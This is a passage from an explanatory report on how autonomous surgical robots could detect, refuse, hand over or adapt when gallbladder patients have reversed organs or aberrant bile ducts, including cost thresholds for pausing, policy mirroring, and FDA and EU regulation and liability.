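The simplest such check could happen before any dissection, when the surgeon looks around the abdomen with the camera. A program could check whether the liver and stomach are on the same sides in the video as on the pre-operative scan. If the sides differ, either the scan or the program's reading of the video is wrong. Turning the camera rotates the picture but never mirrors it, so a program that also had the directions of the patient's head and front could tell a reversed abdomen from a tilted camera.

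Comparing the ducts is harder. Gas in the abdomen and the pull of the instruments move the soft organs, so an MRI scan won't line up exactly with the video. But the program may not need an exact match, because it could compare the number of ducts and where they join. If the MRI showed a right-sided duct joining unusually low and the video model had found only one duct, the program could raise an alarm before the surgeon or robot placed a clip.

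Many gallbladder patients have had only an ultrasound scan, so there is little to compare with the video. The video model would also have to distinguish one kind of duct from another. Two programs both trained on ordinary anatomy could miss the same variants, in which case the second would not help catch them.

An X-ray cholangiogram taken during the operation depends less on the camera. The surgeon makes a small opening in what appears to be the cystic duct, passes a fine tube into it and injects contrast liquid. The X-ray shows where the liquid flows and therefore how the ducts connect, regardless of how they look from outside. The liquid should reach the ducts inside the liver as well as the main duct below. If the ducts inside the liver stay empty, the tube may be in the main duct, below a clip placed there by mistake.

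By then the small opening may be in the wrong duct, but that is usually a much less serious injury than cutting all the way through the duct. The X-ray takes extra time and equipment, and it doesn't show the arteries. Fluorescent dye is quicker, but the surgeon usually views it through the same endoscope.

Someone other than the operating surgeon also needs to read the X-ray, because the surgeons in Way and colleagues' series misread most of the routine cholangiograms that showed an injury. A robot could be programmed to wait until someone has answered specific questions about the X-ray, such as whether both the right and left hepatic ducts have filled. A radiologist who has not watched the dissection may find these questions easier to answer than a surgeon who has already decided which duct is which.

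## Should the robot refuse, hand over or adapt?

When an alarm goes off, the robot could refuse to operate on the patient, stop and hand control to a surgeon, or adapt its perception or movements to the anatomy and continue. The choice depends on how likely a misreading is, how much damage it would do, and how much stopping would harm the patient.

### When stopping is worth it

Let p be the probability that the robot has misread the anatomy and is about to act on the mistake, H the harm if it does, and C the cost of stopping. The robot should stop when

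p × H > C

or, put another way, when p is greater than C/H. As an illustration, suppose that a wrong cut is 1,000 times as bad as a pause. Any chance of misreading above 0.1 percent then justifies pausing. Nobody has measured this ratio, but it isn't extravagant. If a pause takes two minutes, it means accepting about 33 hours of pauses to prevent one bile duct injury.

The usual rate of bile duct injury in keyhole gallbladder removal, 0.3 to 0.7 percent, is above that threshold, and most of these injuries come from misidentification. On these numbers, a robot no better than an average surgeon should pause for a check before the first clip in every operation, even when the patient's anatomy looks normal.

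The rule assumes that stopping prevents the harm. If a check catches only a fraction r of misreadings, the robot should stop when p × r × H > C. In Way and colleagues' series, surgeons correctly read only 9 of the 43 routine X-rays that showed an injury. A check with that success rate would raise the threshold for stopping from 0.1 to about 0.5 percent, because most pauses would not prevent the harm.

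Needless stops can also cause harm. Thompson and colleagues' rule for when a robot should request help accounts for the fact that an unnecessary request may distract a surgeon from another patient. They minimise missed failures plus needless requests, with each needless request weighted by q, the chance that it causes a failure elsewhere. For a single decision, the robot should request help when p > (1 − p) × q, where p is the chance that it fails without help. If one needless request in 1,000 causes a failure elsewhere, the threshold for p is again about 0.1 percent.

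More disruptive responses need stronger grounds. The costs below are invented to show how the threshold changes, with a wrong cut costing 1,000.

| Response | Assumed cost | Worthwhile if the chance of misreading exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause and look again | 1 | 0.1% |
| Hand over to a surgeon in the room | 10 | 1% |
| Postpone the operation | 100 | 10% |

A sensible robot would start with the cheapest response and move down the table only if doubt remained.

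Estimating p is the hard part, because neither a model's confidence nor an alarm score is a probability of misreading. Developers have to measure how often misreadings occur at each score. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 similar cases without a misreading. They could collect that many for ordinary ducts, but not for patients with reversed organs. Even if a robot handled these patients well, developers could not prove it, so the cautious default is for the robot to stop.

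### The last moment before a clip

The robot should be most cautious just before an irreversible step. If it grasps the wrong fold of tissue, it can usually let go and try again. If that mistake is only five times as bad as a pause, the robot should continue unless the chance of misreading the anatomy exceeds 20 percent. Clipping the main bile duct is far worse, so the robot should stop at a much lower chance of misreading.

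A robot can also stop too early. Nobody can be sure which duct is which until the surgeon or robot has cleared the hepatocystic triangle. Careful dissection reduces this uncertainty, though it risks damaging an unseen duct. A robot that had to be as certain before dissecting as before clipping would stop before it exposed the anatomy.

Yee and colleagues built a strict check of this kind into their rabbit operations. Electric current could flow only if the policy's signal passed a threshold on two consecutive requests, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed, and an operator had enabled it. These conditions guard against accidental firing, but none checks whether the jaws are holding the right tissue. A gallbladder robot would also need to check the tissue before the jaws began to close, since the better alarms still take about a second to react.

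### Refusing

Some surgical devices already refuse to operate under certain conditions. Gumbs and colleagues' 2022 review describes a powered stapler, Medtronic's Signia, that measures the thickness of the tissue in its jaws. It won't start if the tissue is too thin or too thick, and it stops if the tissue becomes too thick during stapling. This rule works because the stapler can measure the relevant property and the surgeon holding it can try something else. A robot has no equally direct way to measure whether a duct is aberrant.

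Refusing patients with unusual anatomy lowers a robot's injury rate, but that rate can be misleading because it leaves out the patients refused. Suppose that doctors refer 10,000 patients to a robot, and 1,000 of them have unusual anatomy. The robot injures 0.2 percent of patients with ordinary anatomy and 3 percent of those with unusual anatomy. If it operates on everyone, it causes 48 injuries, a rate of 0.48 percent. If it refuses the patients with unusual anatomy, its rate falls to 0.2 percent.

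The 1,000 refused patients still need surgery. If surgeons injure 1 percent of them, the total is 28 injuries, and refusing was the right choice. If surgeons injure 4 percent, the total is 58, and refusing has made things worse, even though the robot's injury rate is still 0.2 percent. A hospital can tell which has happened only if it follows every referred patient, including those the robot refused.

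If a capable surgeon is available, a patient the robot refuses gets the same care as today, perhaps after a short delay. Refusal does the most harm where surgeons are scarce, and scarcity is one of the main reasons people give for building autonomous robots. The King's College review, *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, puts the worldwide shortfall at about 143.1 million operations a year. Suppose robots could cover all of that but refused 1 patient in 10, the same proportion as the pig organs that Hansen and colleagues discarded. About 14 million people a year would still go without surgery because the developers had found their anatomy inconvenient. This number gives only a sense of scale, since the shortfall covers every kind of operation.

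If a robot refuses patients with unusual anatomy, it collects no recordings from them, so later robots will be no better at treating them unless hospitals record the surgeons' operations instead. Surgeons might also lose the skills that difficult patients require, because they would have less practice if robots did most of the routine operations.

A strict entry test can also exclude patients the robot could have treated. Before each rabbit operation, Yee and colleagues compared six readings of the instruments' starting position with the range in the training demonstrations. In two of the three successful operations, only four of the six readings were within range, so a rule requiring all six would have excluded both animals.

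Many local variants are also found too late for the robot to refuse the operation. Moo-Young and colleagues, for instance, describe a left-sided gallbladder that surgeons discovered only during the operation, by which point a robot would have to hand over or adapt.

### Handing over

A handover requires a surgeon who can take over, and patients seem to assume there will be one. In the interviews for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot operated. They also wanted to know which parts of the operation the surgeon and the robot would each perform.

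If each robot needs its own surgeon, autonomy does little to relieve the shortage of surgeons. One surgeon could supervise several robots, but two robots might need help at once. Suppose one surgeon supervises five robots, and each independently needs help 10 percent of the time. When one robot requests help, the chance that at least one of the other four already needs it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent.

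The surgeon also has to be alert. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* describes how people who supervise automation lose track of what the system is doing and rely too heavily on systems that are usually right. Rare anatomy is therefore especially difficult to handle when the robot is reliable, because after hundreds of uneventful operations the surgeon has good reason to expect the next one to go well.

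*Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human-Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (2024) describes an experimental robot for placing screws in the spine that adds its own drilling force while the surgeon is concentrating. When the surgeon is distracted, the robot stops adding force but still enforces safety limits, so the drilling depends on the surgeon's own push. This combination did better on safety and ergonomics than giving either the robot or the surgeon full control, though only three people took part. A clipping robot could similarly refuse to clip unless someone was watching, but a surgeon could still misidentify a duct while looking straight at it.

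There is little direct evidence on how quickly surgeons can take over. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* calls time the most crucial factor in a handover but says researchers rarely assess handover when they automate surgical tasks.

Researchers have studied handover much more in cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and cites an analysis in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than the average, so a warning timed for the average driver leaves them too little time. If the warning comes too early, drivers may treat it as a false alarm.

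Unlike a car, a surgical robot can usually hold still and wait, unless the patient is bleeding or an instrument is already closing. When it can wait, a few seconds' delay matters less than whether the surgeon understands the anatomy. The driving studies provide little evidence about that understanding, because Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete at the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. A surgeon who takes the controls within three seconds may need several minutes to identify the ducts.

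The surgeon may also repeat the robot's mistake. If the robot has spent ten minutes dissecting the main bile duct as though it were the cystic duct, the exposed tube will look like the cystic duct to anyone who has been watching. The handover screen should therefore show which identifications are uncertain as well as the robot's best guess, and the surgeon should identify the structures afresh before continuing. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of how surgeons control robots, recommends that every automated function declare in advance the conditions it needs, its level of uncertainty, and how it will hand over.

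Researchers have started building robots that decide when to hand over. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) describes a stitching robot that returns control to the surgeon when several copies of its policy produce different outputs. Most earlier systems switched control only at set points in the task. The paper also suggests training the robot on the surgeon's corrections. Each handover in a patient with unusual anatomy would then provide some of the recordings that developers lack.

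However, a robot that often hands over control may be doing so regardless of the patient's anatomy, much as the chat models gave the cautious answer without identifying the variant.

### Running the policy in a mirror

For a patient with complete reversal, there is a simple way to adapt. The software flips the camera image so that the organs appear on their usual sides, runs the ordinary policy on the flipped image, and then mirrors the movements before the robot makes them. If π is the ordinary policy and M is the mirroring, then

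movement = M(π(M(image)))

The software mirrors the movements as well as the picture, which avoids the mismatch that made the Gifu surgeons unwilling to operate from their flipped monitor.

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorDuo*, work out the geometry for robot arms in general. Measure positions from the camera, with x pointing right, y down and z away from the lens. Mirroring changes a shift of (x, y, z) into (−x, y, z). Rotations are a little harder. If R is the matrix that describes a rotation and E is the matrix that reverses x, the mirrored rotation is

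R* = E R E

Applying E on both sides of a rotation gives another ordinary rotation, whereas applying it only once would describe a mirror-image gripper, which no movement can produce. Turns around the left-right axis stay the same, while turns around the other two axes reverse.

For example, the policy, working from the flipped image, might command the gripper to move 5 mm left and 2 mm deeper while turning 10 degrees clockwise around the camera's line of sight. The robot should instead move the gripper 5 mm right and 2 mm deeper while turning it 10 degrees anticlockwise. Commands to open or close the jaws stay the same.

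A surgical robot has two working arms and often several cameras, so engineers would have to change more than the picture and the direction of movement.

| Part of the system | Change for a fully reversed patient |
|---|---|
| Stereo endoscope | Flip both images, then exchange left and right |
| Cameras on the instruments | Flip each image, then exchange the two arms' images |
| Measured instrument positions | Mirror them and exchange the arms before the policy receives them |
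| Movement commands | Mirror them, then send the left arm's commands to the right arm and vice versa |
| Tools | Fit each tool to the opposite arm |
| Ports | Place them in mirrored positions |
| Instructions in words | Exchange "left" and "right" |

The arms swap roles because the right arm appears on the left of a flipped image. If the ordinary policy holds the gallbladder with the left arm and clips with the right, the mirrored version must do the reverse. The ports have to be mirrored too, or the instruments will approach from angles that were not in the policy's training data and may not reach.

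Some of SRT-H's instructions refer to the left or right gripper. These still make sense within the flipped view, but the left gripper in that view is the right gripper to a surgeon looking at the true image. The software would have to swap "left" and "right" in any instruction passed between the surgeon and SRT-H.

A stereo endoscope estimates depth from two images taken side by side. Let f be the focal length in pixels, b the distance between the lenses, and z the distance to a point. The point appears further to the right in the left image than in the right one, by a disparity of

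d = x_left − x_right = f × b / z

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 5 mm apart, a point 100 mm away has a disparity of 50 pixels, and a point 50 mm away has a disparity of 100. Flipping both images reverses horizontal positions, so the disparities become −50 and −100. Software that treats a larger disparity as nearer would then place the farther point in front. Swapping the two images makes the disparities positive again and restores the correct depth. If engineers forgot this step, the robot might reach past a duct or push into it.

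### How well mirrored robots work

No published study appears to have tested a mirrored policy on a surgical robot. The closest evidence comes from robots that handle household objects.

Zhuang and colleagues mirrored the data during training instead of during use. They replaced about half of the recordings in each training batch with mirrored copies. A robot arm learned to pick up a soft toy on the right and put it in a bin on the left, and the team then reversed the layout. Each result below comes from 30 trials.

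| Training | Original layout | Reversed layout, no demonstrations of it | Reversed layout, five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3% | 0% | 3.3% |
| With mirrored copies | 86.7% | 20.0% | 83.3% |

Mirrored copies alone were not enough, but with five real examples of the reversed layout, the robot did almost as well as on the original. The mirrored copies fell short partly because flipping the image also flips the robot. An arm with a joint sticking out to the right appears with the joint on the left, which never happens in reality. In simulation, moving the camera back to show more of the arm cut the success rate on one reversed task by about 30 percent. This might be less of a problem in surgery, because a keyhole camera shows mainly the instrument tips.

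Even five demonstrations would be hard to collect because developers can't easily obtain reversed organs to practise on. An artificial mirrored gallbladder might do for a first attempt.

In *EquiBim*, Zhang, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested mirroring with two arms, which is closer to surgery. During training, they penalised the policy if its response to a flipped image wasn't the mirror image of its response to the original. To mirror a response, they swapped the two arms' commands and reversed those for only some joints, depending on how each joint moves. When they reversed a task in which one arm passes a banana to the other, an ordinary policy failed all ten trials and the policy trained this way succeeded in five.

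The method also reduced performance on some tasks. In simulation, the success rate for passing a block between the arms fell by 15 percentage points in one version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one arm steadies the block while the other does most of the work, so forcing the arms to behave symmetrically can suppress useful differences between them. The arms also have different jobs when clipping a duct.

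*Morphologically Equivariant Flow Matching for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (2026) bases its mirroring on the left-right symmetry of the robot's body. An operating room isn't fully symmetrical, even if the robot is. Cables, the assistant's position and the shape of the tools could make the mirrored operation slightly different from the original.

### Where the mirror fails

Flipping the image works only if the result looks like ordinary anatomy. A liver that lies across the midline still lies across it after flipping. If only some organs have changed sides, flipping corrects those but moves the others to the wrong side.

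Anomalous vessels are more dangerous because the flipped image may look normal. In Krishna and colleagues' patient, for example, flipping would put the liver and gallbladder in their usual places. That could raise the policy's confidence without making the surgery safer, because the policy might proceed as though the misplaced portal vein were in its usual place too.

Mirroring doesn't help with an aberrant duct in a patient whose organs are on their usual sides, because it doesn't change which structures connect to each other.

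Even with a perfect mirror image, the robot can perform no better than the ordinary policy does on ordinary patients. If that policy sometimes mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct, the mirrored version will make the same mistake on the other side. Mirroring an ordinary patient's images by mistake would also make normal anatomy look reversed to the policy, which is the problem mirroring is meant to solve. A surgeon should therefore use the camera to confirm that the organs are reversed before anyone turns the mirroring on.

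### Two views of autonomy

People who favour more autonomy can argue that surgery is never fully predictable, so a robot that works only on familiar anatomy will never be much use. *General-purpose foundation models for increased autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (2024) argues that surgeons can't prepare for every event and that operations require adapting to events "that have never been encountered". It proposes large models trained on varied data as a way to give robots this ability, though it treats when to hand over as the most immediate concern. Thompson and colleagues point to the growing gap between the demand for surgery and the number of surgeons. For a patient with no surgeon within reach, the alternative to an imperfect robot may be no operation.

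Surgeons are imperfect too, and a typical one meets a fully reversed patient at most once in a career. Robots could share a model trained on recordings from many hospitals, which might include more reversed patients in a year than any surgeon will meet in a lifetime. A robot also wouldn't have to operate with a weaker hand, as a surgeon may have to when the organs are reversed. This is perhaps the best argument for adaptation, but nobody has yet collected the data needed to support it.

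In a 2022 review, Gumbs and colleagues ask whether collaborative robots, which share the work with a person, are the safest way forward. They note that other industries have dealt with the limits of computer vision by leaving some of the robot's actions under human control. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) argues for robots that help while the surgeon keeps overall control, because surgery is variable and full autonomy requires an understanding of context that robots may not achieve.

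The case for surgeon control is particularly strong when the anatomy is unusual, because the robot has the least training data for these patients and its alarms are least tested on them. A surgeon can take an X-ray, feel the tissue or call a colleague to look for evidence the camera doesn't provide. *The robotic PIANO* adds that completing single tasks under controlled conditions doesn't show that a robot can manage an operation or a patient.

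Surgeon-led assistance has been tested more than autonomous adaptation, but not in conditions much closer to real surgery. Colan and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and found that 62 percent used artificial models, with the rest split between simulation and removed tissue. About 70 percent concerned robots that steer the camera, and a badly aimed camera is easy to correct. Surgeons generally reported less mental and physical effort with assistance. In one simulated study, teams completed the task every time and had fewer collisions when people controlled the grippers and the AI controlled the cutting tool. Leaving the irreversible step of cutting to the person may therefore not always produce the smoothest movement, but in surgery it matters more that someone has identified the tissue correctly.

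The disagreement is largely about whether a capable surgeon is available and would catch the robot's mistakes. If so, there is currently little reason to let a robot clip or cut unusual anatomy on its own. If no surgeon is available, the case for adaptation is stronger, but the risk is also higher because nobody can repair an injury. The two positions are compatible for much of the operation. A robot could adapt freely while it moves the camera or holds tissue aside, but wait for a surgeon to identify the duct before it closes a clip.

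### Three patients

The best option depends on whether the patient has completely reversed organs, a local variant or severe inflammation. The table applies to a robot that can do at least part of the dissection as well as the clipping and cutting.

| | Refuse | Hand over | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reversal, known in advance | Reasonable if a prepared surgeon is available | Better planned from the start than done midway | Mirroring could work, but is untested in surgery |
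| Extra duct, found during dissection | Usually too late | Best choice, before any clip | Mirroring doesn't help |
| Severe inflammation | May delay urgent treatment | Best done early | More careful dissection may help, but only up to a point |

A patient with complete reversal and a planned operation has the most options, because the hospital can arrange scans, mirror the ports and book a surgeon who has prepared for the case. Handing over midway would be worse than booking a surgeon in advance, because the robot's ports and tools might be on the wrong sides for the surgeon. Mirroring the robot's policy is a reasonable research goal for this patient, provided that scans show no further anomalies. Even if the nearest surgeon is far away, travelling is safer for a patient whose gallstones are not urgent than being the first patient of an untested policy.

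With an extra duct, the robot may get no warning until the dissection is well under way. It should stop at the first sign of a third tube, because a pause does much less harm than cutting the wrong structure. The surgeon can then trace the ducts or take an X-ray. The greatest danger is that the robot fails to detect the extra duct, so a check before the first clip makes sense even without an alarm.

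Severe inflammation is the most common of the three problems and the hardest to handle with a single rule. Refusing every inflamed gallbladder would exclude many of the patients who most need prompt surgery. SRT-H couldn't begin in such a patient until someone had exposed the duct and artery, often the hardest part. A more capable robot might dissect slowly and stop when the tissue no longer separates. The surgeon should take over well before that, while they can still remove only part of the gallbladder or convert to open surgery.

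## What do regulators require, and who answers for the decision?

Neither the US nor the EU appears to have a specific rule for surgical robots that encounter unusual anatomy. A decision to refuse certain patients gets its legal force mainly from the product's label, and the general rules on AI devices give manufacturers considerable freedom in writing that label.

### Putting a refusal on the label

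Every medical device has an intended use, which states what the device does and for which patients. The label also lists contraindications and warnings. A contraindication is a situation in which nobody should use the device, because the risk clearly outweighs any benefit. A warning describes a hazard that calls for care but doesn't rule out using the device. For a robot that clips and cuts during gallbladder removal, an invented label might read:

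- **Intended use:** clipping and cutting the cystic duct and cystic artery in adults, after a surgeon has exposed and identified both.
- **Contraindication:** known complete or partial reversal of the organs.
- **Warning:** the manufacturer has not tested the robot on patients with more than two structures entering the gallbladder. If a third appears, the surgeon should take over.

A contraindication for known variants covers a reversal that shows on a scan, but not an aberrant duct that appears only during the operation. For patients with such hidden variants, the manufacturer should have to show that the robot stops and hands control to the surgeon. A vague contraindication such as "abnormal anatomy" would make the surgeon responsible for detecting every variant without providing any new way to do it.

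Manufacturers tend to describe current robots by the procedures they are used for, as Medtronic did with Hugo. It isn't clear whether the full instructions for Hugo or its competitors mention reversed organs or aberrant ducts. Omitting them would matter much more for an autonomous robot or an AI guidance product than for a console robot, where the surgeon identifies the anatomy.

The FDA sometimes objects when surgeons go beyond the cleared procedures. According to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, the King's College London review, the agency cautioned providers who routinely offered robotic mastectomy and other cancer operations it had not approved. But US law generally lets doctors use a device outside its label, so a printed contraindication doesn't physically stop a surgeon from using the robot. Software can do so, for instance by keeping the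 robot from starting until someone enters which side the liver is on.

The label also affects how much evidence the manufacturer needs. Test data have to represent the intended patients, so a manufacturer that excludes people with reversed organs doesn't have to test on them. This is reasonable for one very rare condition, but much less so for a long list of exclusions.

### What the FDA asks for

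The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is still a draft and covers labelling, data, validation and monitoring after sale. The final version will contain nonbinding recommendations. The FDA wants evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, and gives race, ethnicity, sex and age as examples. Each of those groups consists mostly of people with ordinary anatomy, so a manufacturer could report good results for all of them without testing any patient with an aberrant duct.

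The FDA put this guidance on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has since moved it to the top list for fiscal 2027, together with its guidance on surgical robots.

The FDA published its draft guidance on surgical robots in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that the 50-page document covers system delays, instrument control, visualisation, software, clinical data, labelling and training. The agency has scheduled a separate workshop on autonomy for 2 and 3 December. The FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) describes the workshop as an exchange of ideas about benefits and risks, so detailed requirements for autonomous robots probably won't come soon.

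Most surgical robots in the US are class II (moderate-risk) devices. Many reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under the FDA draft, an AI device can be equivalent to a device without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A robot that chooses which tube to clip seems to raise a different question, because with a console robot the surgeon makes that choice.

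The King's College review warns of "predicate creep", in which manufacturers add significant features to existing devices while still claiming equivalence. A device might at first only highlight the cystic duct on the screen. Later versions might suggest where to put the clip, and then place it. Each change looks small, but by the last one the robot is making the decision. The review suggests that more autonomous robots may need to move to class III, the highest-risk class. It also cites a study in which recalls of AI devices largely involved recently cleared products with poor clinical validation, often cleared through the 510(k) route.

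There are few surgical precedents. Reinke and colleagues counted more than 1,000 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2017 up to 2025. Only six came through its general and plastic surgery panel, and 17 through gastroenterology and urology.

A manufacturer may want to retrain its model as recordings of rare anatomy accumulate. Most AI software cleared by the FDA stays the same after clearance, and changing it requires another review. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes how a manufacturer can get the agency's agreement to specified changes in advance. Retraining on more aberrant ducts might qualify. Removing the contraindication for reversed organs would probably need its own review, because it would extend the device to new patients.

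Once a device is on sale, US manufacturers must report any death or serious injury that it may have caused or contributed to. The King's College review notes criticism that the reporting databases capture AI failures poorly, and proposes new categories such as model drift, a gradual decline in performance. A field for the patient's anatomy would also help.

### What the EU asks for, and from when

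A surgical robot that contains AI must satisfy two sets of EU rules. The Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including conformity assessment and post-market monitoring. MedTech Europe (2026), the device makers' trade body, had argued for a single pathway through the medical device rules. It reports that the May 2026 negotiations exempted industrial AI from the AI Act, but not medical devices.

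*Medical Device AI Now Has Until August 2028* (Chen, 2026) includes data governance and human oversight in what manufacturers must prepare for. Article 10 of the Act requires test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. This leaves the same gap as in the US, because a dataset can match the population closely and still contain no patients with reversed organs.

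Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system and override or stop it. A stop button would help a surgeon who notices a mistake, but most of the surgeons in Way and colleagues' series had not noticed theirs. A useful test of oversight would therefore measure how often supervising surgeons catch a wrongly chosen duct.

Amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 set two compliance dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, confirms that medical devices fall under the later date, a year after the original one. The European Commission can limit AI Act requirements that duplicate the device rules, so these may still change.

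| Rule or document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft since January 2025 |
| FDA guidance on surgical robots | Draft since September 2026 |
| FDA guidance on planned changes to AI devices | Final since August 2025 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Applies now |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties for medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

Surgical robots also have a safety standard, IEC 80601-2-77, which belongs to a family of standards for electrical medical equipment. According to the King's College review, regulators and manufacturers usually treat soft-tissue robots as electrical devices because current ones can't act on their own. The review describes the standard as welcome but says more work is needed. A robot could be electrically sound and move exactly as commanded, but have a vision model that can't recognise an aberrant duct.

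### Evidence without an ordinary trial

A conventional trial can't settle whether a robot is safe for patients with reversed organs. Suppose surgeons injure the bile duct in 0.5 percent of these patients and the robot injures 1.5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 1,550 patients

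where p₁ and p₂ are the two injury rates. At 1 reversed patient in 10,000, researchers would have to screen about 31 million gallbladder operations to find the 3,100 they need. For a variant found in 1 patient in 100, they would need about 310,000 operations, which is still far beyond a normal trial.

Testing whether a model recognises the anatomy takes far fewer patients than measuring injuries, because every patient yields a result, whereas few are injured. If a model makes no mistakes on 59 patients with a variant, its error rate on similar patients is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Enciu and colleagues found 121 published patients with reversed organs, so a test set of 59 might just be possible if surgeons kept usable video of about half of them.

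A test set that deliberately includes many rare patients is called enriched. Its overall score needs adjusting before anyone applies it to a normal hospital. Imagine 100 patients with a variant, of whom the model misreads 20, and 900 ordinary patients, of whom it misreads 18. The raw error rate is 3.8 percent. If only 1 percent of real patients have the variant, the expected rate is

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 2% ≈ 2.2%

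Readers can't tell from either total that the model fails on one variant patient in five, so developers should report the two groups separately. The ordinary videos should also come from the same surgeons and cameras as the variant ones. Otherwise, an alarm could score well by detecting an unfamiliar camera rather than an unfamiliar duct.

Hospitals would have to pool their cases to build such a set. A useful registry would include cases that went badly, and would store the scans, the operative video, a confirmed description of the anatomy and the outcome for each case. Privacy is harder to protect than usual, because a person with reversed organs may be identifiable from little more than their age and hospital. The King's College review favours federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without sending out their raw data. This would help with common duct variants, but a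 hospital with one reversed patient has little to train on. The 2026 amendments extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain biases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It is unclear whether this covers a bias against unusual anatomy.

Simulation could supply any number of variants. Developers could move the junction of a duct millimetre by millimetre to find where the robot starts to fail. A failure in simulation is a good reason to investigate, but a success is weaker evidence, because simulated tissue may be easier to read than real tissue and nobody can check a simulated aberrant duct without some real ones for comparison. Synthetic images have the same limitation. Regulators have not settled how much weight to give simulation, and industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to address it in the surgical-robot guidance, according to RAPS's *Key groups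 ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*.

Developers could keep pig organs like those that Hansen and colleagues discarded and use them as real test material, at almost no extra cost.

Another promising idea comes from an August discussion paper on generative AI, in which the FDA (2026) considers tests modelled on how clinicians qualify, with a benchmark first and then confirmation in realistic conditions. The paper may not cover surgical robots, but a clipping robot would rank high on both of its measures of risk, which are how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the options for the second stage of testing, from reanalysing old patient data to a randomised trial. One is shadow deployment, in which the software runs during normal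 care without influencing it.

Shadow deployment suits rare anatomy well. Software in many hospitals could record which tube it would have clipped, and reviewers could compare this with what the surgeon found. This would collect unusual cases for years without exposing anyone to the robot's mistakes. But it can't test the robot's movements, and the surgeon's identification may be wrong.

Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. This seems unwise for a robot that cuts ducts, because even 100,000 operations a year would include only about ten patients with reversed organs, and the manufacturer might learn of a weakness from an injury.

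### Who is responsible for a missed variant?

Several people could have prevented the injury, and each controls a different part of the process.

| Party | What to establish after a missed variant |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Whether it tested the robot on this variant, or warned that it had not |
| Hospital | Whether it passed on known anatomy and kept a capable surgeon available |
| Surgeon | Whether they could have seen the variant in time to stop the clip |
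| Radiologist | Whether the variant was visible on the scan and in the report |

The King's College review predicts that liability will be ambiguous as long as people and AI share the work. It argues that surgeons should keep making the decisions, partly for this reason and partly because AI will struggle with outlier cases and surgeons understand the situation better. In its model, the AI offers several next steps, each with a probability of success, and the surgeon chooses one, changes it if necessary and carries it out. In the journal's announcement, *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery*, lead author Prokar Dasgupta says human surgeons "must continue to be the chief decision-makers".

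This makes it clearer who decided, but it may not prevent many injuries. The review itself cites evidence that people and AI together do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions. For an aberrant duct, the probabilities on the screen may also be badly wrong, because they come from patients with ordinary ducts.

The main objection to leaving responsibility with the surgeon is that they could take the blame for a weakness in the model that they had no way to discover. The manufacturer knows which patients' data it used to train the model, while the surgeon may have only a second or two to question a high-confidence choice. Making the manufacturer liable would give it a reason to test on variants and write an honest label. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive moves somewhat in this direction. It treats software as a product, so an injured patient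 must show a defect but doesn't have to prove negligence. The directive is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

US law is less uniform. In 2017 the Washington State Supreme Court ruled that the maker of the da Vinci robot had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it, as well as the surgeon. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the strictest FDA route, blocks many state-law claims that a device was unsafe. Class III devices generally need this approval, so moving autonomous robots into class III could bring more scrutiny before sale and make it harder for patients to sue the manufacturer afterwards.

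It seems fairest to assign responsibility according to who knew about the risk and could have acted on it. If a radiologist reported a low-joining right hepatic duct and the hospital never entered it into the robot's plan, the hospital is mostly at fault. If no scan showed the duct and the manufacturer had never tested the robot on this variant, the surgeon's share should be small, unless the robot had stopped and the surgeon told it to continue.

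### What to tell the patient

The King's College review recommends that consent cover how far AI is involved in the procedure and, separately, whether anyone may reuse the patient's data. Patients should be able to accept AI-assisted care but decline the reuse, and to change their minds later.

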